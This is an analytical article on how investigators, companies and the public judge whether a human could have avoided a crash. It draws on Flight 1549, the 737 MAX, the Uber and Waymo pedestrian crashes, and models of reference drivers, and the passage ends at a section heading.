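On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. When investigation documents came out the next year, CBS News reported that the plane would have barely made it back to LaGuardia if he had turned at once.

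The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had tested this in April 2009 at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes 20 attempts to land at LaGuardia or at Teterboro, another nearby airport. Each began in the simulator just before the engines failed, and the pilot turned towards a runway immediately afterwards. The investigators discarded five attempts because of poor data or simulator faults, which left these:

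| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

Even with an immediate turn, pilots landed safely only about half the time. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 27% to 79%.

These pilots also had a big advantage over the real crew, because the investigators had told them exactly what was coming. None of the A320 operators the NTSB contacted trained pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude, and Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet. Flight 1549 never got much higher than 3,000 feet. The investigators made one more attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and choose a plan. The pilot failed to land on runway 13, where most of the earlier attempts had succeeded.

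One failure is weak evidence, because a single attempt would fail half the time even if half of all attempts after a 35-second delay would succeed. The right delay is also uncertain. Sullenberger told controllers about a minute after the bird strike that he didn't think they could reach LaGuardia, but he may have reached that view earlier.

The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. This conclusion has support beyond the delayed attempt. Sullenberger called turning back an "irrevocable choice", because a plane that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land, and a direct return would have taken it over Manhattan. Airbus said in a filing, quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible but that the Hudson seemed the most appropriate choice.

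In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) calculated how long after the bird strike the plane could still have returned to LaGuardia. The result depends heavily on the plane's glide ratio, which is how far it travels forward for each foot of height it loses. They first used 17.25 to 1, a published estimate for an A320 without thrust. At that ratio, the plane could reach LaGuardia if it turned back 28 seconds after the strike, but not 32. They then used 19 to 1, since the left engine still had some power, and found that the plane could return after 36 seconds, but not 40. The NTSB's delay of 35 seconds falls between the two limits, so raising the assumed glide ratio by about 10% makes the return possible.

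Even the longer limit requires excellent flying. The last available path to a runway requires a 45-degree bank, and the calculation assumes that the pilot holds the best gliding speed. Sullenberger thought he had held that speed until he prepared to land, but the flight recorder showed that he flew more slowly for most of the descent. The calculation could also be too pessimistic in places. It produced no path to Teterboro, although Paul and colleagues had landed there in their own simulator. They did not estimate the chance of success when wind, thrust and pilot error are all uncertain, leaving that to future work.

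A pilot who knew what was about to happen could therefore have returned perhaps half the time, but one taken by surprise probably would not have. As with the van, the answer depends on when the imagined human takes over.

The Toulouse sessions tested another assumption about pilots. The A320's approval for emergency landings on water assumed that it would come down at about half a degree below horizontal. Pilots made 12 usable attempts to do this. In 11 of them, they came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, a range that includes Sullenberger's angle of 3.4. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique.

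### The pilots Boeing expected

The approval of the 737 MAX also relied on assumptions about pilots, with much worse results. The plane had a software function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to tilt the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set it off on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

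Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could correct it without exceptional skill. It expected them to act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and to follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. The procedure includes using two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. These assumptions, which were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, led Boeing to class the hazard as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

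Boeing did check this with pilots in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the movement of the tail. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews had to pick out the tail movement from several other problems, which the pilots in Boeing's tests did not have to do.

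After the crashes, some people argued publicly that better pilots would have coped. Their best evidence is the Lion Air plane's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely. That captain used the switches, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew that crashed had time to do the same, since they countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes. They had even extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, before retracting them.

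The Ethiopian crew also had information the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the plane's manual with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian pilots did turn them off, but flight recorder data suggest the power was back on about half a minute before the crash.

This is a reasonable case, but the successful crew is weaker evidence than it seems. That crew didn't respond immediately either. The software pushed the nose down several times before the captain used the switches. He then turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. One success in three is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

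The Ethiopian flight suggests that knowing about the switches might not have been enough. After the pilots cut the power, the tail was still in the wrong position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the plane level. They may have restored the power so they could move the tail with the motor, which would fit the two short nose-up commands they gave next.

Some pilots probably would have done better. Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some can stay focused through almost unlimited warnings. But Boeing's assessment depended on ordinary pilots coping too. If 90% of crews would have landed safely, it would be fair to say after either crash that another crew would probably have survived, but airlines would still lose one plane for every ten times the fault occurred.

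The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had already found that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

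These findings undermine Boeing's assumptions but don't settle the argument about the crews. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB was also working from preliminary information, and its report includes no experiment in which ordinary crews face the whole emergency without warning. Such an experiment would help to show what share of crews would have landed safely.

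### The crash that looked unavoidable

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The next day, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). Moir had seen footage from the car, but Phoenix New Times later pointed out that her department had only just begun investigating.

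The police then released a video that seemed to support Moir. CBS News reported that the car's lights did not illuminate Herzberg until a second or two before the impact. Some experts disagreed with Moir from the start, and one told KQED that Herzberg "did not come out of nowhere".

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that investigators visited the road at the same time of night and could see much better than the video suggested. The road had street lights, and the camera was unlikely to show exactly what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

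Four days after the crash, the police tried to measure from how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. An officer of about her height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path while a colleague drove the same car towards the officer. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres). This is probably close to the maximum, because the driver was going at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

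The NTSB worked out from the car's data that Herzberg was already in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was 107 metres ahead, with nothing blocking the operator's view. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Tempe police went further in their final report, calling the crash "entirely avoidable", according to The Star's *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018).

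Both conclusions are about an attentive driver, whose ability Moir had underrated. Uber had also relied on its operators to pay attention, but it overrated how well they would do so with little to do except watch a car that could usually drive itself. While the car was moving on public roads, this operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB described such long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine closely. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules.

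### How a reconstruction reaches its answer

To judge whether a driver could have stopped in time, an investigator needs the car's speed and position, which may come from a data recorder, a video or skid marks. The investigator then works out where the driver could first have seen the hazard, and calculates the stopping distance from an assumed response time and braking rate, as in the van case. If the hazard was visible from further away than that distance, the driver could have stopped.

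Uber's car averaged about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, over the last 5.6 seconds. If its brakes were like the van's, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop once braking began. The table shows what would have happened with different sight distances and response times.

| Where the driver first sees Herzberg | Response in 1 second | Response in 1.5 seconds | Response in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
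| 38 m away (about 2 seconds before impact, as in the video) | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 34 mph | Hits her at 43 mph |
| 44 m away (one reading of the police report) | Hits her at 9 mph | Hits her at 27 mph | Hits her at 43 mph |
| 107 m away (the NTSB's clear line of sight) | Stops 62 m short | Stops 52 m short | Stops 33 m short |

Someone who does the arithmetic correctly but trusts the video will conclude that the driver could not have stopped. Using the NTSB's line of sight instead, the same person would conclude that almost any attentive driver could have, because there were more than four seconds in which to start braking.

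Even with a clear line of sight, a driver may not notice someone at night, when even a safety vest may not be visible beyond about 40 metres. Tempe's street lights would have helped, but some attentive drivers still might not have recognised Herzberg at 107 metres.

A reconstruction is easily misreported, as two accounts of the 44-metre (143-foot) figure show. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) reported that, according to police, an attentive operator could have *reacted* 143 feet before the impact and stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. But Phoenix New Times described 143 feet as the distance at which 85% of motorists could have *seen* her.

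The first version makes more sense because the car would have stopped about 100 feet after the driver reacted, which is realistic if braking began at that point. If the driver only saw Herzberg there, the driver would have had less than half a second to start braking and still stop within 100 feet. The difference matters because a driver who saw her at 143 feet and took 1.5 seconds to brake would have hit her at about 27 mph.

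The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a driver can sometimes avoid a crossing pedestrian without stopping. Slowing down gives her more time to get out of the way. Volvo simulated what the car's own emergency braking system would have done if Uber's software had not switched it off. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction, with the system starting to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of them, she had time to move past and the car missed her. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

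A person who braked equally hard at that moment might have done as well. But if Herzberg had become visible only when she appeared in the video, the driver would have had to respond in about 0.6 seconds, which is very fast for a response to something unexpected. At 44 metres, the driver would have had about 0.9 seconds.

Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements, and nobody knows how likely each one was, so its result doesn't mean that there was an 85% chance of avoiding her. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in showing that its system would have helped.

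An investigator can deal with uncertainty by using a range of values for each input and giving more weight to the likelier ones. Repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges gives the proportion of drivers who would have avoided the crash. Suppose, for example, that 80% of attentive drivers would have noticed Herzberg early enough to avoid her easily. The other 20% would have noticed her only at 44 metres, and one in ten of them would have responded fast enough. The overall chance of avoiding her would then be

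0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 82%

These percentages are only an illustration. The real answer depends on how many drivers would have noticed her early, and neither the police nor the NTSB measured that. The NTSB's conclusion that a driver would probably have had time therefore fits the evidence better than "entirely avoidable".

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

The early claims about all three cases were wrong, or at least too simple, but that doesn't show that most such claims are. People remember these cases partly because the first account of them turned out to be doubtful. When a police officer says after an ordinary crash that a careful driver would have stopped, usually nobody checks, and hardly anyone hears about it if the officer is right.

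It's also hard to decide which claims to count as errors. The claim that Flight 1549 could have returned is true for some pilots who turned immediately, but probably false for a surprised crew. Boeing's assumptions failed, but the public claim that better pilots would have saved the two planes may still be right. Moir said only that the Tempe crash would have been "difficult" to avoid, which would be true if drivers couldn't see Herzberg until she was about 40 metres away.

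Even with perfect scoring, three cases would be too few to estimate the error rate. If two of three randomly chosen claims were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

To estimate the rate properly, researchers would have to draw a random sample of claims from ordinary accident reports before anyone knew which were right, then test people in each situation without warning them. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a wrong claim. For example, they might count "any driver would have stopped" as wrong if fewer than 95 in 100 drivers stopped.

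## Do the model drivers used to judge automated cars behave like people?

Regulators and carmakers can't put unwarned volunteers through every dangerous situation they want to study. To test an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions), they often instead use a reference driver model, a computer model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond in a given traffic conflict. If the model avoids a crash in simulation, testers conclude that a human could have too.

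That conclusion depends on how closely the model matches real drivers. Two models in a UN regulation brake at quite different times from real drivers, one later and the other earlier. Waymo's newest model matches people much better in three kinds of conflict between cars. Waymo has also made a claim about how hard a human driver would have hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV, but the published tests of the new model include no similar case.

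### The UN's two model drivers

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car along a motorway. It requires them to reduce risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, and offers two models as guidance on which crashes that driver could prevent. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes both models. They can brake but not steer, and they cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

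The first model follows fixed rules. When another car cuts in, the model doesn't react until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for the driver to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. After those 1.15 seconds, it brakes only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their current speeds. Its deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, slightly more than the van's.

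The 1.15-second delay is the same however abruptly the other car moves. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of its lane. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is about 0.1 metres over the line when the delay ends. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no thresholds with scores between 0 and 1. It predicts whether the other car's path will cross its own, then calculates two scores. One measures whether a defensive driver would already be slowing down, and the model brakes in proportion to it, by up to 4 metres per second every second. The other measures whether a crash is imminent, and can raise the braking to 6.

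### How real drivers compared

To see whether real drivers behave like this, Olleja and colleagues used recordings from an American study of more than 3,000 volunteers in cars fitted with cameras and radar. From 685 cut-ins, almost all of them near-crashes, they kept 38 in which they could reconstruct both cars' movements and the driver had braked without being noticeably distracted. In a simulation of each event, they removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let one of the models take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

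| Compared with the human driver | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |

The first model typically braked half a second later than the human. Its three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, as expected with a fixed delay. The second model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary highway traffic, it often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

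The humans avoided a crash in all 38 events, but the researchers had left out events that ended in one. Even so, only three of the original 685 events were crashes, or 0.4%, while the first model crashed in 8% of its events. Leaving out the milder near-crashes could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. The gap in timing is a little less certain, because the researchers counted a driver as reacting once the car was slowing by just 0.2 metres per second every second, which can happen when someone lifts a foot off the accelerator.

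The volunteers also weren't chosen for being careful, and two thirds of the drivers in these events were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. Olleja and colleagues think they were probably average drivers or slightly worse. If so, a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did, which makes the first model look worse and the second model's early braking somewhat easier to defend.

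If the model human brakes too late, a regulator may excuse an automated car for a crash that most people would have avoided, and if it brakes too early, the regulator may blame the car for a crash that people could not have avoided. For example, a car in the next lane might wobble slightly and then swerve across two seconds later. A model that brakes too early would already have slowed down at the wobble, which even a careful human might reasonably ignore.

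The study covered only cut-ins, so the models may do better or worse in the regulation's other two situations. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on both near-crashes and crashes, and comparing when the models brake as well as whether they crash.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has used a model called NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), which represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking away. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no human is always this attentive. NIEON is therefore meant to be harder to beat than an average driver.

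NIEON is mainly a model of when a driver responds. According to Schumann and colleagues, it measures response time from the moment events stop matching what the driver would have expected by default, for example when an oncoming car leaves its lane. Someone therefore has to decide what the driver would have expected.

Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts, the software and NIEON each took the place of a road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. The software prevented 12 of the crashes. NIEON prevented 10 and made five of the other six less severe. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

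These results compare the software with a model, so they support a claim about people only if NIEON responds as an attentive person would. The reconstructions can't show that it does, because they all come from fatal crashes and leave out similar conflicts in which a human driver got away safely.

### The 2026 Reference Driver

In 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more complete model in *Nature Communications*. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to avoid observations that would surprise them. Schumann and colleagues describe a cycle with four main steps.

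Most driver models use the other car's position and speed directly. This one uses only the angle the other car fills in the driver's view and how quickly that angle grows, which psychologists call looming. A car of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of roughly *w*/*d*, and if it gets closer at speed *v*, the angle grows at roughly *wv*/*d*², so looming is four times weaker at twice the distance. For a car 1.8 metres wide that is getting closer at 5 metres per second, the angle grows by about 0.8 degrees per second at 25 metres but only 0.2 at 50. The model does not register looming below a set threshold, which is partly why it responds late when a distant car brakes.

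The model predicts what the other car will do by generating many possible paths for it, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. At first, it assumes that an oncoming car will stay in its lane. Once that car crosses the line, it gives more weight to paths that break the rules, and its predictions spread out.

**Accumulated surprise.** The simulated driver always has a plan, such as continuing at the same speed. The model scores how badly this plan would turn out, given the predicted paths. A likely collision adds a lot to the score, while leaving the lane, losing speed or braking harshly adds less. The scores add up over time, and the driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.

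The model then tries a limited number of new plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating, and chooses the best one it finds. If that plan also starts to go badly, the total builds up again and triggers another change. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulated example, two cars are travelling at about 34 mph, one and a half seconds apart, when the front car brakes hard. The model driving the rear car takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and another 0.6 to reach the threshold for making a new plan. With the delay at the pedals, the rear car begins to slow 1.4 seconds after the front one. This reaction time results from the situation rather than from a preset value.

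### Testing the Reference Driver

The researchers compared the model with people in three conflicts, each with one other vehicle. In the first, the car ahead braked. The model's response times closely followed the pattern in a review of earlier experiments. Like people, the model braked harder when there was less time.

The second was the oncoming car from the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which 19 of 22 British drivers (86%) crashed when the car came straight at them. The model crashed in about 82% of runs of that version and, like the drivers, nearly always avoided a crash in the other two. But when the other car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

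The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit these first two conflicts, so a good match was not very surprising. The third conflict was a better test because they left the settings unchanged. It came from a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. In one version, the turning car started from a standstill, and in the other it never stopped. Each version had 26 drivers. The model avoided most crashes in the first version and often crashed in the second, as the drivers did. Its typical response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

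The model crashed a little less often than people when the other car never stopped. About a tenth of the human drivers in that version hit the car without reacting, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't simulate distraction. Its response times also varied less than people's, since every run used the same simulated person.

Some of the model's human-like crashes come from deliberate limits on how well it can predict and plan. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of the runs where the oncoming car headed straight at it, down from 82%. When they removed the uncertainty from its predictions, it avoided every crash in the second and third conflicts. But Schumann and colleagues point out that such confident swerving worked only because of how these conflicts happened to unfold.

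Changing one setting can shift the model's answer to "would a human have crashed?" by 30 percentage points. This matters because Waymo uses the model to judge its own software, and four of the seven researchers work for the company. A slower or clumsier model driver would make Waymo's cars look better. The test with unchanged settings gives some protection against this, as does Waymo's release of the research code for non-commercial use, which lets others repeat the tests.

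The researchers fitted the model to what volunteers typically did, including their crashes. It is therefore better evidence of what an ordinary attentive driver would do than of what a careful driver should do, although Waymo calls it a "careful, competent human driver benchmark".

The tests also leave out a lot of ordinary driving. Schumann and colleagues note that looming describes objects straight ahead, and that the model would need other measures for someone crossing the road, such as a pedestrian. It also needs further work on darkness, glare, and several road users hidden behind obstacles. So its success with cars is not yet good evidence that it would match human drivers when a child runs out from behind a car.

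### The crash in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on video from the car and the school. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left at a stop sign. Five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane. The child got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV in front of it.

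The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in clear, dry weather. It braked, then hit the child with the front right of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. The company said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it didn't name the model or show the calculation. The model probably wasn't the Reference Driver, since the journal accepted the paper on it only in May.

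By a rough calculation, the claim implies that the software started braking about 0.27 seconds before the human would have. This assumes that both brake at a constant 0.8 g (7.8 metres per second every second), that the brakes work instantly, and that the car hits the child at the same place. By the formula from Svenson's braking experiments, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2. The software must therefore have started braking about 2 metres earlier, the distance a car covers in that time at 17 mph.

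A computer could plausibly have an advantage of that size, but the exact figure of 14 mph is very sensitive to response time. On the same assumptions, a human 0.16 seconds slower than Waymo's model would have hit the child at the full 17 mph, and one 0.33 seconds faster would have stopped just in time. Even attentive people's response times vary by more than that, so a more accurate claim is that some attentive drivers would have stopped in time and others would have hit her at speeds up to 17 mph. The proportion at each speed depends on the range of response times, which Waymo did not give.

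### Slowing down before the child appears

The calculation also assumes that the human approaches at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to this assumption in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026). He thinks the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who responds to the risks in the street before anyone runs out. In his view, a model like NIEON can show what happens once the child is visible, but not whether the car should already have been going slower.

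Suppose the human driver takes one second to start braking. If he was approaching at 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph, he must have been about 8.8 metres away when she appeared. In the next table, that distance stays the same and only the approach speed changes. The software starts braking 0.27 seconds before the human.

| Speed of approach | Human | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 24 mph |
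| 20 mph | Hits her at 20 mph | Hits her at 15 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 m short | Stops 3.0 m short |

A human driving at 12 mph would have done better than the software at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. This doesn't depend much on assuming a one-second response time. If a human driving at 17 mph would hit the child at 14 mph, the same human driving at 12 mph would stop before reaching the child, provided their response time is the same at both speeds and above about 0.3 seconds, and hardly anyone responds to a surprise faster than that.

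The table assumes that the car is the same distance away when the child runs out, whatever its speed, and that she stays in its path. A driver who had slowed down earlier in the street would probably have been further back when she appeared, which would have given them both more time. She had also nearly crossed in front of the Waymo when it hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her. But a driver doing 25 mph might have passed before she ran out.

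The table supports Koopman's point about speed, but it also shows why Waymo might be proud of its car. A human driving at the speed limit would probably have hit the child without slowing at all. The NTSB's account puts the car at 17 mph, which suggests that it doesn't simply drive at the limit until it sees a child. But the car had just turned at a stop sign, so it may have still been speeding up rather than driving slowly because it was near a school.

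Koopman objected before the NTSB published its account. He acknowledged that outsiders didn't know whether the car had adjusted its driving, but saw no reason to give Waymo credit for caution it hadn't claimed. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might even have taken a different route. That would have been difficult for a car dropping off a passenger at the school, though it could perhaps have stopped further away. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should share the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

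Waymo's researchers recognise Koopman's distinction. Scanlon and colleagues separate a driver's ability to avoid entering a conflict from the ability to avoid a crash once in one, and say they used NIEON to study the second. This is a legitimate way to measure how well software reacts, but the result is misleading when used to answer the broader question of whether a careful human would have hit the child.

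Waymo says that the Reference Driver can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. This claim has some basis, because the model was developed from an earlier model of routine driving, including driving past objects that block the view. But Schumann and colleagues tested the new model against people only in conflicts that another vehicle had started. To support its broader claim, Waymo would have to show that the model approaches a line of cars outside a school at the speeds careful people choose.

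Those speeds would also help settle the argument about Santa Monica. Waymo's car did better than most people would have if most drivers pass that queue at 20 mph or more during drop-off, and worse, despite reacting faster, if most slow to 12 mph. Koopman could still say that everyone *should* slow to 12 mph, as the judge in the BMW case said a careful driver would have been doing 10 mph at most.

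After a crash, it is easy to name a speed that would have been low enough. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article that favours automated driving, warns that if people define reasonable caution only afterwards, they can blame the car for every crash. But the writer doesn't think this excuses Waymo here, because the signs of danger were plain beforehand. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the regulator's notice of its investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. People who don't know about the crash could watch the video up to a few seconds before the child appeared and say how fast they would drive.

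Changing Lanes suggests setting strict rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones. Engineers would then know what the software must do, and neither critics nor companies could choose the standard after the event. The rules would still need a sensible boundary, since this child was about 12 metres beyond the end of the 15 mph zone.

Both federal investigations concern more than reaction time. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car had used appropriate caution near the school, and said it would examine whether the software keeps to posted speed limits. It has also asked Waymo how the company maps school zones and works out the speed limit in each one. When NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March, it had not yet determined the probable cause. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School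 Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

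## Do people judge machines against a better human than exists?

Jurors, judges and the public compare an automated car with a driver they imagine, not with a model driver that has published settings. In a British study, the imagined driver hardly ever had an accident. People may overestimate human drivers, or they may know what humans are like and want machines to do better. There is some evidence for both. But people don't always judge the machine more harshly, and in some medical cases they seem to hold a human to the machine's standard.

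### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops about what the public takes this standard to mean. The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

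Most of the drivers thought most people on British roads were already careful and competent, but none of the 14 non-drivers in Leicester did. They described frequent crashes and impatient drivers who "want to beat you to it", though some wondered whether they remembered bad driving more vividly than good. National figures for deaths and serious injuries mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted drivers thought the numbers were reasonable for the amount of driving people do, and the others thought they were high.

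Study participants who were presented with road incidents rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse them. They said a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

Together, these answers seem to imply that most British drivers would have avoided nearly all of the incidents. That would be impressive, since even Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver didn't prevent every simulated crash, although those crashes were probably harder to avoid.

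The participants may not have been so optimistic, however. The researchers had told them that "careful and competent" was a high standard and shown them a graph placing it well above average driving. Someone who accepted this could say that such a driver would have avoided the incident and still make no prediction about ordinary drivers. The study also reports few counts, so the two answers may have come from different people. Its sample was not representative of the country, and it didn't test how real drivers would have handled the same incidents.

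The share of participants who thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles rose from 38% (33 of 87) before the workshops to 73% (61 of 84) afterwards, once they knew how demanding it was. They still disagreed about who met it. Among the non-drivers in Stirling, some thought it should describe the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers qualified.

Some participants openly wanted automated vehicles to do more than a human could. Non-drivers in Leicester expected an automated vehicle to respond correctly to a road sign hidden from view, though they wouldn't expect this of a careful and competent human. A non-driver in Norfolk said of the benchmark, "I don't think it should be based on humans and what humans do." But another person in the Leicester group pointed out that we don't ban everyone from driving after one accident, and thought automated cars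 deserved "that same chance".

### Who gets the blame

Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of the cars, one driver controlled the car and a second monitored and could step in if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine. When only the monitor made a mistake, by steering into the pedestrian, people mostly blamed the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine.

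In other stories, the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither driver steered away. When a human and a machine shared the car, people blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two experiments and 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points.

This was mainly because people blamed a machine less when a human was there to share the blame. In the second experiment, a machine that drove alone received an average rating of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a machine that made the same mistake while a human monitored it.

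The result is different when the human and the machine are in separate cars. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 317 people five stories in which either a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed. Overall, people blamed machines more for the same mistakes, as they had in an experiment with 198 people. But they blamed both kinds of driver less in complex situations, where the average blame rating was 47 out of 100, compared with 73 in simple ones.

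American judges showed the same pattern. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 531 judges a case in which a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had just glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates, but they assigned the self-driving taxi 52% of the fault on average, compared with 43% for the human-driven one.

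This difference could decide whether the pedestrian gets paid, because she would receive nothing if a judge thought she was more than half to blame. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of the judges blamed her little enough for her to receive something, compared with 51% when a human drove it.

Judges' views of the human driver also depended on the driver's name. In Minnesota and Texas, 60% of judges assigned at least half of the fault to a driver called Bonnie, compared with 43% for one called Brad. Bonnie's result was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving taxi's. So the judges probably didn't have one fixed idea of how well a human taxi driver should drive.

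### Why the results differ

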